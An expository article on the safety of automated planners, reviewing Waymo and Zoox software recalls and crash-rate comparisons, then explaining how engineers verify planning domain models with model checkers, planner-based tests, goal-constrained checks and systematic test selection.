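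The school-bus recall is the clearest example. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The cars had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. It caused this behaviour only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then calculated that they were blocking the bus and moved out of its way. Waymo's repair stopped the cars from prioritising clearing the way over staying still.

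Wrong priorities may also have contributed to the recall over freeway construction zones. On 18 May 2026, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes this to giving too much priority to other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. For the flood recall, Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that a car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. As in the pole recall, the planner may have used the wrong costs in these cases, although the filings don't describe how it made its choice.

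At speeds above 40 mph, Zoox's cars could predict with too much confidence that a car creeping out of a driveway would continue into their lane. Because the Zoox planned its path around that prediction, it might not react in time if the other car stopped instead. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) followed a collision of this kind in Las Vegas.

The table also uses NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) for gates and chains, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) for lane crossings, and *Ads software may cause unexpected hard braking* (2025). Its information on Waymo's two November 2026 recalls comes from press reports, mainly AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

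| Recall | What the cars did | Vehicles | Harm recorded | Remedy | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, 25E019 | Braked hard unexpectedly | 258 | Rear-end collisions | Software update | Unsafe plan |
| Zoox, 25E-029 | Planned a path on a wrong prediction | 270 | One collision, no injuries | Software update, April 2025 | Unsafe plan |
| Waymo, 25E-034 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | 16 collisions, no injuries | Software update, complete by 26 December 2024 | Unsafe plan, perhaps also unrealistic |
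| Waymo, 25E084 | Passed stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Software update, November 2025 | Unsafe plan |
| Zoox, 25E090 | Crossed lane lines near junctions | 332 | 62 crossings, no collisions | Software updates, November and December 2025 | Unsafe plan, perhaps some incorrect execution |
| Waymo, 26E026 | Drove into a flooded lane | 3,791 | One empty car swept away | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy pending in May 2026 | Unsafe and unrealistic plan |
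| Waymo, 26E035 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries listed, no reported injuries | Software update, June 2026 | Unsafe plan |
| Waymo, 26E086 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 incidents, no collisions | No freeway driving; final remedy pending in November 2026 | Unsafe plan |
| Waymo, 26E087 | Moved off after an officer had signalled it to stop | 4,488 | One collision | Software update, complete by 6 November 2026 | Unsafe plan |

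The number of vehicles is a poor measure of severity. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so the number mostly reflects the fleet's size at the time.

Several of these classifications are uncertain. Waymo attributes the gate collisions to how its cars detected or responded to the barriers, and the filing gives no further cause. Either way the plan was unsafe, but only a wrong response would be the planner's fault. If the route continued beyond a locked gate, the plan was also unrealistic. Zoox lists "poorly executed attempts" to avoid blocking junctions among the causes of its lane crossings, which could mean that the cars carried out sound plans badly or that the plans themselves were bad.

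The collision that led to the hand-signal recall involved a wrong belief about the state. An officer waved the car to a stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car drove forward into another vehicle. It apparently did not retain the instruction after losing sight of the officer, much as Uber's software in Tempe discarded an object's earlier positions. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* probably describes the same collision, and it lists property damage but no injuries.

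Two other Zoox recalls are not in the table because they seem to concern detection more than planning. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes how a car setting off from a stop could lose track of a person lying beside it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes cars that might not detect heavy smoke at emergency scenes. The boundary between detection and planning faults is debatable, since a more cautious planner could keep the car stopped until it had accounted for everyone it had recently detected.

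### What the filings leave out

None of the nine recalls followed a known death. But companies write the filings themselves, and other sources sometimes give a fuller account. Waymo's flood filing ends with the car proceeding "at reduced speed". According to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026), floodwater then carried the empty car into a creek in San Antonio, and crews recovered it four days later. The filing also doesn't mention that another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the same city 16 days earlier.

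The school-bus counts also differ. Waymo reported 12 citations, while CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* gives 20 illegal passings known to Austin's school district and six known to Atlanta's. Both could be right, because Waymo counted only citations it linked to this fault. School bus drivers also notice when a car passes them illegally, but a car that drives too close to a road worker at night may leave no record outside the company.

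A company and its regulator may disagree about whether a known event reveals a defect. NHTSA's *Investigation* began with reports of sudden braking that led to rear-end collisions. Zoox (2025) told NHTSA that its vehicles' hard braking was neither a defect nor an unreasonable risk because the events were rare and mild, but it filed a recall "in light of NHTSA's position".

The record also over-represents unsafe plans relative to failures to plan. No recall in the table covers a car that stopped because it couldn't find a way forward, although stopped Waymos held up emergency crews during the San Francisco power cut. Recall filings describe the risk of a crash, and a stationary car usually doesn't cause one. The filings also leave out passengers' fear. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told reporters that he expected to die as his Waymo sped through a construction zone with police behind it (CBS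 News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

A completed fix doesn't always end the problem. The NTSB is investigating a Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, about two months after the software update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after the fix. Waymo also resumed freeway driving in June 2026 with new software for construction zones, but by November its cars had entered closed lanes again. California barred them from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

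### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo publishes the largest comparison with human drivers, based on crash reports it must file with NHTSA. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
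| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The top row corresponds to about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault. Even if planning faults had caused all three, the rate would be one serious crash per 90 million miles. On these figures, unsafe plans can be catastrophic but usually aren't.

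The human benchmark comes from police reports of crashes involving passenger vehicles, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes. It doesn't correct the serious-injury figures this way, so they probably make human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

The result depends on that benchmark, and Waymo, which has the most to gain, chose the method. The benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the Phoenix figure, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are close. Even if the San Francisco benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo would still have 80% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers. The research has passed peer review, according to Quartz (2026), which covered an earlier version based on more than 220 million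 miles.

Coverage is a more serious limitation. According to Quartz, analysts object that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The benchmark excludes freeways, so it can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the roads involved in two of the recalls. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as when a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a cyclist. The figures cover only Waymo, so they don't measure how safe Zoox's or Baidu's cars are.

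The totals also don't show what caused the crashes. Among the main types of injury crash, Waymo's improvement over human drivers is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 against the 169 expected for human drivers. Inattentive drivers behind a Waymo may have caused many of these, but some could have happened because a Waymo braked for no good reason. Someone would have to examine each crash to find out.

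### Faults shared by every car

Cars running the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day, while human drivers mostly make their mistakes independently of one another. An average doesn't show this difference.

Suppose each of 3,000 cars has a 1 in 3,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, the fleet will average one a day and have more than five on about 0.06% of days. Now suppose the failures all come from a single rare condition, which has the same 1 in 3,000 chance of occurring each day and makes every car fail at once. The average is still one failure a day, but the fleet will run for about eight years, on average, before all 3,000 cars fail together. Someone who looked only at the first five years would probably conclude that the cars never fail. For N cars, the standard deviation of the daily count is √N times as large in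 the shared case, or about 55 times for this fleet.

Real faults fall between these extremes, because not every car encounters the triggering condition. The seven cars that entered the Bay Area construction lanes on one day are a small example of clustered failures.

Even a fault that affects one car at a time can go unnoticed if it is rare enough. If a fault caused one fatal crash per billion miles, there would be a 76% chance of seeing no such crash in 271.3 million miles. Those miles also span many software releases. The school-bus fault appeared with one release, so it could affect only the miles driven after that release, but the average also included years of driving without it.

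Shared software lets a company correct a fault across its fleet faster than anyone could correct a bad habit in as many human drivers. Zoox paused its driverless cars after the Las Vegas collision on 8 April 2025 and had updated all 270 affected cars by 17 April.

### Spacecraft

The published accounts of Deep Space 1 and Perseverance describe no loss caused by an onboard planner, and the Remote Agent's deadlock only interrupted a trial. Two missions are too few to estimate the risk. Even if onboard planners destroyed half the spacecraft that used them, there would be a one-in-four chance that both of these survived. These two missions also can't show whether another was lost this way.

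The Remote Agent also controlled Deep Space 1 for only a few days, which left little time for faults to appear. Unlike a car in a freeway lane, the spacecraft could wait safely while engineers looked for a fault.

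## How can a domain model be checked for unsafe plans?

Before a system goes into use, engineers can have a program search its domain model for plans that break a safety property. The model is a good place to start because each application needs its own, whereas planners change little between applications. Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005), in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, write that most errors had turned out to be in the models and that few tools existed for checking them.

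### Searching every reachable state

To use a model checker, an engineer first translates the domain model into the checker's input language. Each action becomes a transition, which the checker can take in any state where the action's preconditions hold. The engineer then writes the safety property in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of states. Two of its operators matter most for safety:

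- G p ("globally") means that p holds in every state of the sequence.
- F p ("eventually") means that p holds in at least one state of the sequence.

For the warehouse robot, the property is G(robot at store → store empty), where the arrow means "implies". The checker starts from the initial state, tries every action possible there, and does the same from each new state it reaches. It stops when it runs out of new states or finds a violation, in which case it returns the actions that led there as a counterexample.

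In the correct warehouse model, the search ends after 13 states without finding a violation. If the modeller forgot the precondition "store empty" for the move into the store, a search that tries shorter sequences first returns three steps: move to corridor, open the door, move to store. No planner would return this sequence for a delivery, because the robot never picks up the parcel. But the sequence leads the engineer to the missing precondition, and the same omission allows the unsafe five-step delivery.

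A faulty model can also pass the check. In the model where opening the door doesn't add "door open", the robot can't get into the store. The property therefore holds in all ten reachable states, and the model passes even though it can't produce a delivery.

The choice of model checker can greatly affect speed. Pecheur describes a comparison of Spin, Murphi and SMV on a small part of the Remote Agent's planner model, which researchers had translated by hand, leaving out its timing. SMV took about 0.05 seconds, while the other two took about 30 seconds.

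### NASA's checks with Spin

In *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners*, Smith, Holzmann and colleagues (2005) translated a planner's input model into Promela, the input language of the model checker Spin. They also formally specified what makes a plan desirable, so that Spin could search for undesirable ones. In *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, Havelund, Groce and colleagues automated the translation for Aspen, the planner that commanded NASA's EO-1 satellite. Testers usually checked an Aspen model by generating around 100 plans and reading them.

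Havelund and colleagues demonstrated the method on an invented rover that drills a hole, charges its battery and sends its results to a spacecraft. The battery starts at 75 units and must never fall below 10. Drilling uses 70 units, sending uses 30 and charging adds 25. They used Spin to check the claim that the rover can never send anything. A counterexample is a sequence of actions that ends with sending, so it is a plan.

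In Spin's first plan, the rover sent its results before drilling, because the model didn't require a full data buffer for sending. After adding that precondition, Spin found no plan, because the rover needs 100 units of charge and has 75 + 25 = 100, which would leave the battery at 0 instead of the required 10. Raising the starting charge to 85 and the battery's capacity from 100 to 110 produced a sensible plan. A final check found no way to send results without drilling first.

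A model checker can also expose a failure to plan, but the engineer must still find the right repair. If a real rover's battery started at 75 units, changing that number in the model would just make the planner produce an unrealistic plan instead of no plan.

For EO-1, the designers worried that the satellite's two instruments might read from and write to its data recorder at the same time. The model had well over 100 activities. In the largest run, Spin explored 2.5 billion states without finding a violation, but the run used a memory-saving technique that doesn't cover every state. Havelund and colleagues therefore claim only a "high probability" that no unsafe plan exists, and they give no figure.

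### Testing a model with its own planner

An engineer can also use the planner itself to look for faults. Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat (2009), in *PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains*, give several reasons to do so. A model may have too many states for a model checker to search completely, but a planner can still search some of them. PDDL models can include durations and costs, which are hard to translate for a model checker. A model checker also reports success when a rule holds only because the situation it covers never arises, as with the robot that can't get into the store.

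Raimondi and colleagues base their tests on a coverage requirement for critical aviation software, under which testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "a or b", three tests are enough: only a true, only b true, and neither true. They extend this requirement to rules about sequences of states. For each condition in a rule, their tool PDVer generates a formula describing the plans in which the rule holds because of that condition.

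Take the warehouse rule that either the robot is not at the store or the store is empty. The formula for testing the condition "store empty" is

G(¬s ∨ e) ∧ F(s ∧ e),

where s stands for "robot at store" and e for "store empty". The rule must hold throughout, and at some point the robot must be in an empty store. If e were false at that point, the rule would fail. PDVer translates such formulas into PDDL constraints, and the planner looks for a plan that satisfies them. The correct warehouse model has one, the six-step delivery. The model with the faulty door action has none, so this test exposes the fault that the model checker missed.

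In a positive test like this one, the planner should find a plan. In a negative test, it shouldn't. For example, an engineer might ask for a plan in which the robot is in the store while people are. The results need careful reading, because some planners can miss a plan that exists:

| Test | Planner finds a plan | No plan exists, and the planner finds none | A plan exists, but the planner misses it |
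|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | The model passes | The model doesn't allow the tested situation | False alarm |
| Negative | The model has an error | The model passes | The error stays hidden |

A hidden error is the worst of these outcomes, because an engineer can easily mistake it for a pass. A planner that may miss plans is good at finding unsafe ones, but it can't show that there are none.

Raimondi and colleagues tried PDVer on a rover model from a planning competition. A test that covered every location on the map had no plan, but the same test for a single location had one. They explain that the failure didn't indicate an error in the model, because the problem didn't allow the rover to reach every location. The extra constraints from the tests didn't noticeably increase planning time.

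### Counterexamples that no planner would return

Suppose the warehouse manager adds a rule that the robot must never be in the corridor without the parcel. A model checker finds a one-step violation, because the robot can leave the bay without picking anything up. Four of the 13 reachable states break the rule. But no delivery plan passes through any of them, since the robot can't go back for the parcel.

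An engineer who treated this counterexample as genuine might make "robot holds parcel" a precondition for moving to the corridor. Deliveries would still work. But if a later job only required the robot to clear the store, and there was no parcel at the bay, the planner would find no plan. Shrinah and Eder warn that false counterexamples lead designers to restrict a model unnecessarily, and that the changes can introduce real errors.

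Shrinah and Eder find an example in the work of Smith and colleagues. The system had two activities that produced data, two that consumed it, and a buffer that held four blocks. The planner's goal was to schedule five data-producing activities, and Spin checked whether every plan did so. Spin returned a counterexample that ran both data-consuming activities first, while the buffer was empty, and then filled the buffer with four blocks, which left no room for a fifth. Shrinah and Eder argue that no sound planner would return this sequence, because it doesn't reach the goal.

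That is true, but the property in this case was the same as the goal, so it would hold for any model if an engineer checked only sequences that reach the goal. The counterexample did reveal a dead end in the model, and Vallati and Chrpa found that dead ends can slow a planner down badly.

Havelund and colleagues warned that a check on all sequences has to be limited to those that achieve "some meaningful goal", and they wrote one of their rover properties that way. Shrinah and Eder later added a general method and a proof, though they believed they were the first to introduce verification restricted to a planning goal.

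### Blocking the model at the goal

Shrinah and Eder call a counterexample valid if it breaks the safety property, reaches the goal and contains no redundant steps. They change both the property and the model to find such counterexamples.

Let p be the safety condition and g the goal. Instead of G p, the model checker tests

p′ = ¬(F ¬p ∧ F g).

The part in brackets describes a sequence in which p is false at some point and g is true at some point. The ¬ in front means that no such sequence exists, so a counterexample to p′ must both break the safety condition and reach the goal.

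This formula alone still allows sequences that reach the goal safely and break the safety condition afterwards. A planner would never return those extra steps because it stops at the goal. Shrinah and Eder therefore add "g is false" to the preconditions of every transition, so that in the changed model, M′, no transition can occur once the goal holds.

They also check beforehand that the planner can reach the goal. If it can't, no sequence satisfies F g (the goal is eventually reached), and the check passes only because there are no plans to test.

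The proof compares M′ with the original model, M. Every plan in M that ends when it first reaches the goal is also possible in M′, because the added precondition blocks only actions after that point. Everything possible in M′ is also possible in M, because M′ only adds preconditions.

If the checker returns a counterexample, that sequence contains a state where p is false and a state where g is true. No state can follow the one where g is true, so p must be false in that state or an earlier one. Since the sequence is also possible in M, the original model allows an unsafe plan.

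If the checker searches all of M′ and finds no counterexample, then p holds throughout every sequence in M′ that reaches the goal. Those sequences include every plan in M that ends when it first reaches the goal, so all those plans are safe.

The argument that a model is safe is convincing, but the argument that every counterexample is valid has a gap. Blocking removes the steps after the goal but not redundant steps before it. Suppose the robot can sound a horn in the corridor, no delivery requires the horn, and the safety property forbids it. The checker can return, as a counterexample, a seven-step delivery that sounds the horn, but a planner that returns no redundant steps would leave the horn out. An engineer can catch such cases by removing the offending step and testing whether the remaining steps still reach the goal.

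Shrinah and Eder limit their method to planners that never return redundant steps. This limit is stricter than necessary when the checker finds no counterexample, because the proof then covers any plan that ends when it first reaches the goal, even if the plan contains a detour.

### The same check with a planner

A planner can do this check without a model checker. PDDL 3.0 lets a modeller put constraints on the whole sequence of states as well as on the last one, and Shrinah and Eder add the negation of the safety property as such a constraint. For the warehouse, the planner would have to find a plan that delivers the parcel and at some point puts the robot in a store it hasn't cleared.

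The planner they used, MIPS-XXL, translates the constraint into a small automaton and builds it into the model. In the warehouse, this would add one fact, "violation has occurred", which starts false, becomes true when the robot enters an uncleared store, and must be true at the end of the plan.

If the planner finds a plan, that plan is unsafe. If it searches every possibility and finds none, every plan for this goal is safe. A time-out doesn't show whether an unsafe plan exists, so Shrinah and Eder had MIPS-XXL search breadth-first, trying all shorter sequences before longer ones.

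The translation leaves the preconditions of the original actions unchanged, so the planner can still add actions after reaching the goal. If the robot delivered the parcel safely and violated the property later, "parcel at store" would still be true, and the planner could return the whole sequence as an unsafe plan. An engineer can prevent this by adding "g is false" to those preconditions too.

### The cave-diving example

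Shrinah and Eder demonstrate the method on a domain from a 2014 planning competition, in which divers photograph places in an underwater cave. A diver can carry up to four tanks of oxygen and uses one for every swim between neighbouring locations and one for every photograph. The diver can surface only at the entrance, L0, after a decompression manoeuvre. The safety property is that whenever the diver is at an underwater location other than L0, the diver or the location has a full tank.

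The goal is to have a photograph of the neighbouring location, L1, and the diver out of the water. To let the tools explore every state, Shrinah and Eder used a single diver and changed some actions so that the diver could go back in after a dive. They then ran four checks:

| Check | Counterexample | Why no planner would return it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety property only | Prepare one tank, enter the water, swim to L1 | It achieves nothing |
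| Property and photograph, but no return to the surface | Prepare two tanks, enter the water, swim to L1, take the photograph | It leaves out half of the real goal |
| Property and full goal, without blocking | Prepare four tanks, enter the water, swim to L1, take the photograph, swim back, decompress, enter the water again, swim to L1 | It continues after reaching the goal |
| Property and full goal, with blocking | None | – |

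Spin ran all four checks. MIPS-XXL ran all but the third and gave the same results. The last check was exhaustive in both tools, so the model is safe for this goal, provided the translation into Promela is correct.

The counterexample found with the incomplete goal shows that the model itself doesn't keep the diver alive. The diver's safety depends on the goal including a return to the surface. Shrinah and Eder call a goal without this step illegal, which the competition's rules support, but an operator could still forget it, and a sound planner can then return a plan that drowns the diver. A successful goal-constrained check therefore applies to the model and the goal together, and an engineer might prefer a model that is safe whatever the goal.

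### How much searching the method needs

Shrinah and Eder counted the states each kind of check visits, rather than timing it, so that others could repeat the results on any computer. They used artificial models in which each action raises or lowers one variable by one.

The first model had four variables, each ranging from 0 to 31, which gives about a million (32⁴) combinations. The critical variable determined both the goal and the error. The goal was always at 14, while the error varied from 1 to 31.

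When the error came before the goal, the goal-constrained check visited more states than an ordinary check, because it had to find a path from the error to the goal rather than stop at the error. This extra work shrank as the error moved closer to the goal. When the error came after the goal, no valid counterexample existed, and the goal-constrained check had to search every state it could reach to confirm that.

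The second model had five variables that ranged from 0 to 15, which again gives about a million combinations. It contained no error, and the goal varied from 1 to 14. Here Spin visited fewer states with the goal than without it, because the search never went past the goal. If the critical variable starts at 0 and the goal is at 1, the blocked model contains only two of that variable's 16 values, or an eighth of the combinations. With the goal at 14, it contains 15 of the 16, so the goal rules out far fewer states.

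MIPS-XXL, by contrast, visited more states in the goal-constrained check than in the ordinary one once the goal was beyond 3. The automaton that records a violation enlarges the model, and this soon outweighed the saving from stopping at the goal.

The goal-constrained method therefore needs the least computation when the model is safe and the goal is close. These experiments compare the two kinds of check on models made of a few independent counters, but real domain models have far more complicated structures.

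### One goal and one starting state at a time

A goal-constrained check covers one goal and one initial state. Shrinah and Eder point out that planners also work on one problem at a time and that real goals typically use few kinds of fact, so an engineer might be able to check every goal. This depends on the application. For example, if a job can ask for any combination of the waiting parcels, each extra parcel doubles the number of possible goals.

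An ordinary check covers every goal, because if no state reachable from the initial state breaks the property, no plan that starts there can break it. It therefore makes sense to run the ordinary check first and add the goal only if the check finds a counterexample that looks irrelevant.

Both kinds of check start from a particular initial state, so the result may not hold for a job that starts differently. *Verifinsta*, by Grundke, Röger and Helmert (2026), presents a tool that tests whether the modeller intended a given problem to be allowed. PDDL by itself allows even a problem in which a block starts on top of itself. Grundke and her co-authors use an extension of PDDL in which the modeller writes rules for legal initial states and a goal common to all problems. The warehouse modeller could require the door to start closed, and the tool would then reject the job in which a worker had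 left it open.

The tool removes all actions from the model and makes "the initial state is legal" the new goal. Without actions, the only possible plan is the empty plan, so a planner finds a plan exactly when the initial state is legal.

Grundke and colleagues tried this on 1,688 problems from a 2023 planning competition. The tool accepted 1,560, rejected 13 and ran out of time or memory on 115. One of the rejected problems marked a tile as clear although a robot was blocking it, the kind of error that can lead to an unsafe plan. The rules can also be wrong. In a domain about making sandwiches for children, the tool at first rejected 127 of 188 problems, mostly because a rule tied the number of bread portions to the number of sandwiches instead of the number of children.

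### What the translation leaves out

A model checker searches the translated model, which may differ from the model the planner uses. Shrinah and Eder did not verify their translation of the cave-diving domain. Havelund and colleagues' tool leaves out durations, real numbers and priorities, and engineers have to rewrite some functions by hand.

If the translation drops a precondition or a timing constraint, the checker considers more sequences than the planner can produce. It may return false counterexamples, but if it finds no counterexamples, the original model is safe too. Dropping an effect is more dangerous because the checker can miss an unsafe plan. For example, if the translation omitted that drilling uses power, the checker would never find the sequence that drains the battery.

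Some planners also follow rules that are not in the domain model. *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) describes a planner that has to schedule maintenance for the European spacecraft Mars Express every two to five orbits. That rule is in a specialised part of the planner's program, so a check of the domain model alone could return a plan with badly spaced maintenance that the planner would never produce. Adding the goal wouldn't remove this kind of false counterexample. Cesta and colleagues added tools to check finished plans as well as the model.

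### When the system leaves its plan

Shrinah and Eder discard any counterexample that doesn't reach the goal, because a sound planner won't return it. But the system can still end up in the final state of such a counterexample if something goes wrong during execution. A diver needs three tanks to photograph L1: one to swim there, one to take the picture and one to swim back. If one turns out to be empty, the diver is stranded at L1 after taking the photograph, which is where the counterexample for the incomplete goal ends.

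Stopping a verified plan partway doesn't violate the property, because the property has held in every state so far. But the planner may then receive a new goal, such as returning to the surface without a photograph. The original check didn't cover that goal or the new starting state.

An ordinary check also does not test for faulty execution, because it covers only sequences in which each action's preconditions hold in the model. When the warehouse executive sends the robot into the store before the clearing step has finished, it violates a precondition, so neither kind of check would find the collision. To find it, an engineer would have to add the fault to the model, for example as a version of the clearing step that leaves somebody inside.

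The objection is a good reason to keep the discarded counterexamples, but not to change the model for each one. An engineer can check whether a single fault could take the system from a verified plan to the state in each counterexample. A single fault could do this to the diver, and a spare tank would help. A gripper failure at the bay may also leave the robot in the corridor without its parcel, but the harm is probably small.

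### Proving that two models are equivalent

An engineer may want to replace a trusted model with a new one, such as a version rewritten to speed up the planner or one learned from example plans. D-VAL, a tool by Shrinah and colleagues, tests whether two models are functionally equivalent, meaning that both can solve the same problems, though perhaps with different plans. The result holds for any set of objects, initial state and goal.

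The tool first uses a planner to find and remove shortcuts, which are actions that have the same overall effect as a sequence of other actions. It then uses a logic solver to look for a one-to-one mapping between the two models' facts that makes the models match, since they may use different names for the same fact, such as "door open" and "entrance clear".

Shrinah and colleagues ran D-VAL on 75 comparisons built from 13 competition domains, and it confirmed equivalence in less than 43 seconds in every domain they examined. But if either model contains two actions with the same effects, D-VAL can't disprove equivalence, so the result may be inconclusive. It also can't compare models with different numbers of facts, so it can't check some common ways of rewriting a model for speed.

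Functionally equivalent models can differ in safety. Suppose that in one model, a robot can drive from the bay to the packing hall, which is full of people, and from there to the store. A second model adds a direct route from the bay to the store. Both models solve the same problems, and D-VAL would remove the direct route as a shortcut. But a planner that prefers short plans would take the direct route in the second model, while in the first it would have to send the robot through the hall.

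A proof of equivalence also doesn't show that the trusted model is correct. If that model lacks the precondition "store empty", a faithful copy will lack it too, and D-VAL will correctly confirm that the two are equivalent, so somebody still has to check the trusted model against the warehouse.

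## Why does verifying the domain model hold up deployment?

Checking a domain model takes a long time because people do most of the work, and they have to repeat much of it whenever the model changes. The checks also cover only some of the situations the planner may face. The Remote Agent is a well-documented case because Smith and colleagues recorded what they tested, what they found and how long each task took.

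### Testing the Remote Agent planner

Every six to eight weeks, the project released a new version of the software for testing, and the testers ran the planner on the full set of cases. A run of 289 cases took about six work-weeks, even though programs generated the cases, ran them and checked the results. Testing one version could therefore last almost until the next arrived.

The testers described the planner's input with 20 parameters, such as the start time of the plan, the position of the camera switch and the duration of turns. They chose two to ten values for each parameter. Even these few values can be combined in about 31 billion ways, although operational rules exclude some combinations.

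They used two methods to select cases. In the all-pairs method, every value of each parameter occurs at least once together with every value of each other parameter. Suppose the warehouse door can be open or closed at the start, its power can be on or off, and the parcel can be light or heavy. There are eight combinations, but four cases cover all the pairs:

| Case | Door | Power | Parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
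| 1 | Closed | On | Light |
| 2 | Closed | Off | Heavy |
| 3 | Open | On | Heavy |
| 4 | Open | Off | Light |

The saving grows with the number of parameters. A few hundred cases can cover all pairs in a system with 80 or more parameters. But the method doesn't guarantee that every combination of three values is tested. The four cases above would miss a fault that appears only with a closed door, no power and a light parcel.

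The all-values method starts from an input known to give a valid plan and changes one parameter at a time until every value has occurred. It tests fewer combinations than the all-pairs method, but when a case fails, the tester knows which value caused the failure. An all-pairs case differs from the baseline in several values, so the reason for a failure is often hard to find. The testers diagnosed the all-values failures first and then looked for the same causes among the all-pairs failures.

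Smith and colleagues list 126 all-pairs cases, 119 all-values cases and 22 cases for the planner's interfaces with other software. They don't explain the remaining 22. Together with bugs that turned up during development, the tests revealed 193 defects:

| Kind of defect | Found by all-values cases | Added by all-pairs cases | Found in other ways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence (no plan within the time limit) | 20 | 12 | 1 | 33 |
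| Correctness (the plan breaks a requirement) | 37 | 5 | 9 | 51 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 52 |
| Engine (the planning program itself) | 22 | 5 | 30 | 57 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 | 193 |

The two systematic sets caught 88% of the convergence and correctness defects, but only about half of the others. These are shares of the known defects, so the true shares were lower if the planner had defects that nobody noticed.

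The all-pairs cases were most useful for finding convergence defects. Smith and colleagues suggest that a planner often runs out of time because several constraints interact, which is less likely when only one value changes.

Both sets missed one defect involving the ion engine. It depended on how long the engine took to start, how soon the next period for navigation images began, and how long the spacecraft took to turn towards the first asteroid. The team found it by chance while integrating the software. Testing every combination of three values might have missed it too, because all three quantities were continuous and the testers had chosen a few values of each largely by intuition. Smith and colleagues explain that an equation relating the three quantities would have identified the values worth testing.

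The bottleneck was the testers' labor rather than computing time. Of the 5.6 work-weeks in their breakdown, they spent 3 updating and debugging the cases and tools, mainly because the planner's inputs and interfaces had changed. They spent another 1.5 reviewing results and about one filing bug reports and confirming repairs. Running the cases and the checking programs took about half a day of work.

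Failures to produce a plan took the longest to diagnose, at 8 to 10 work-days in a typical cycle, compared with 2 to 3 for incorrect plans. A tester can see which step of an incorrect plan is wrong, but when there is no plan, the tester has only the record of the search to examine.

The team kept the number of cases manageable by testing small variations of the two sets of goals it expected to use in flight. Compressing the longer trial into two days then left less slack between activities, so the planner had to backtrack more and sometimes failed to finish in time. Smith and colleagues describe these new failures in one passage but write in another that the change exposed no new bugs.

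Once the goals were final, the team identified 25 start times at which the plan's structure would change, and ran 88 cases at, near or between them. These cases revealed two more bugs. They also showed that the planner would find no plan at 0.5% of possible start times, or about 14 minutes in total if the possible start times were spread evenly over two days.

The planner showed no fault in flight, but Smith and colleagues write that they still had no objective measure of its reliability. A few successful plans can't provide one, because a planner that fails on one request in ten still has a 59% chance of handling five in a row.

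### What a program can decide

Ideally, the team would have proved that the domain model always satisfies the requirements. Smith and colleagues thought that whether a domain model does this was "almost certainly undecidable in general", meaning that no program could give the right answer in every case. They didn't prove that claim, and whether it is true depends on what the program has to decide.

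For a single problem with a fixed list of true-or-false facts, the question is decidable. With n facts there are at most 2ⁿ states, so an exhaustive search always ends. It may take far too long, because 30 facts allow about a billion states and 60 allow about a billion billion. Sheng and Bercher (2026) note in *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. The memory required grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Looking for an unsafe plan is equally hard, since adding the fact "violation has occurred" turns it into an ordinary planning problem.

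Checking every problem that a model allows is harder because the number of objects has no limit. A program could check the warehouse with one parcel, then with two, and so on. It would eventually find any violation, but it would never finish if there were none.

No method can verify every domain model if memory is unlimited. A domain model can simulate any computer program by using objects as memory cells. Deciding whether that program ever reaches a forbidden state is equivalent to the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be undecidable.

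Some models can still be easy to verify. In the warehouse, no action can break the safety property if it holds beforehand. An engineer can confirm this with one check for each of the six actions, and the result applies to any number of parcels. But a proof of this kind can fail even when the property is true, and the engineer then has to work out which additional facts the proof needs.

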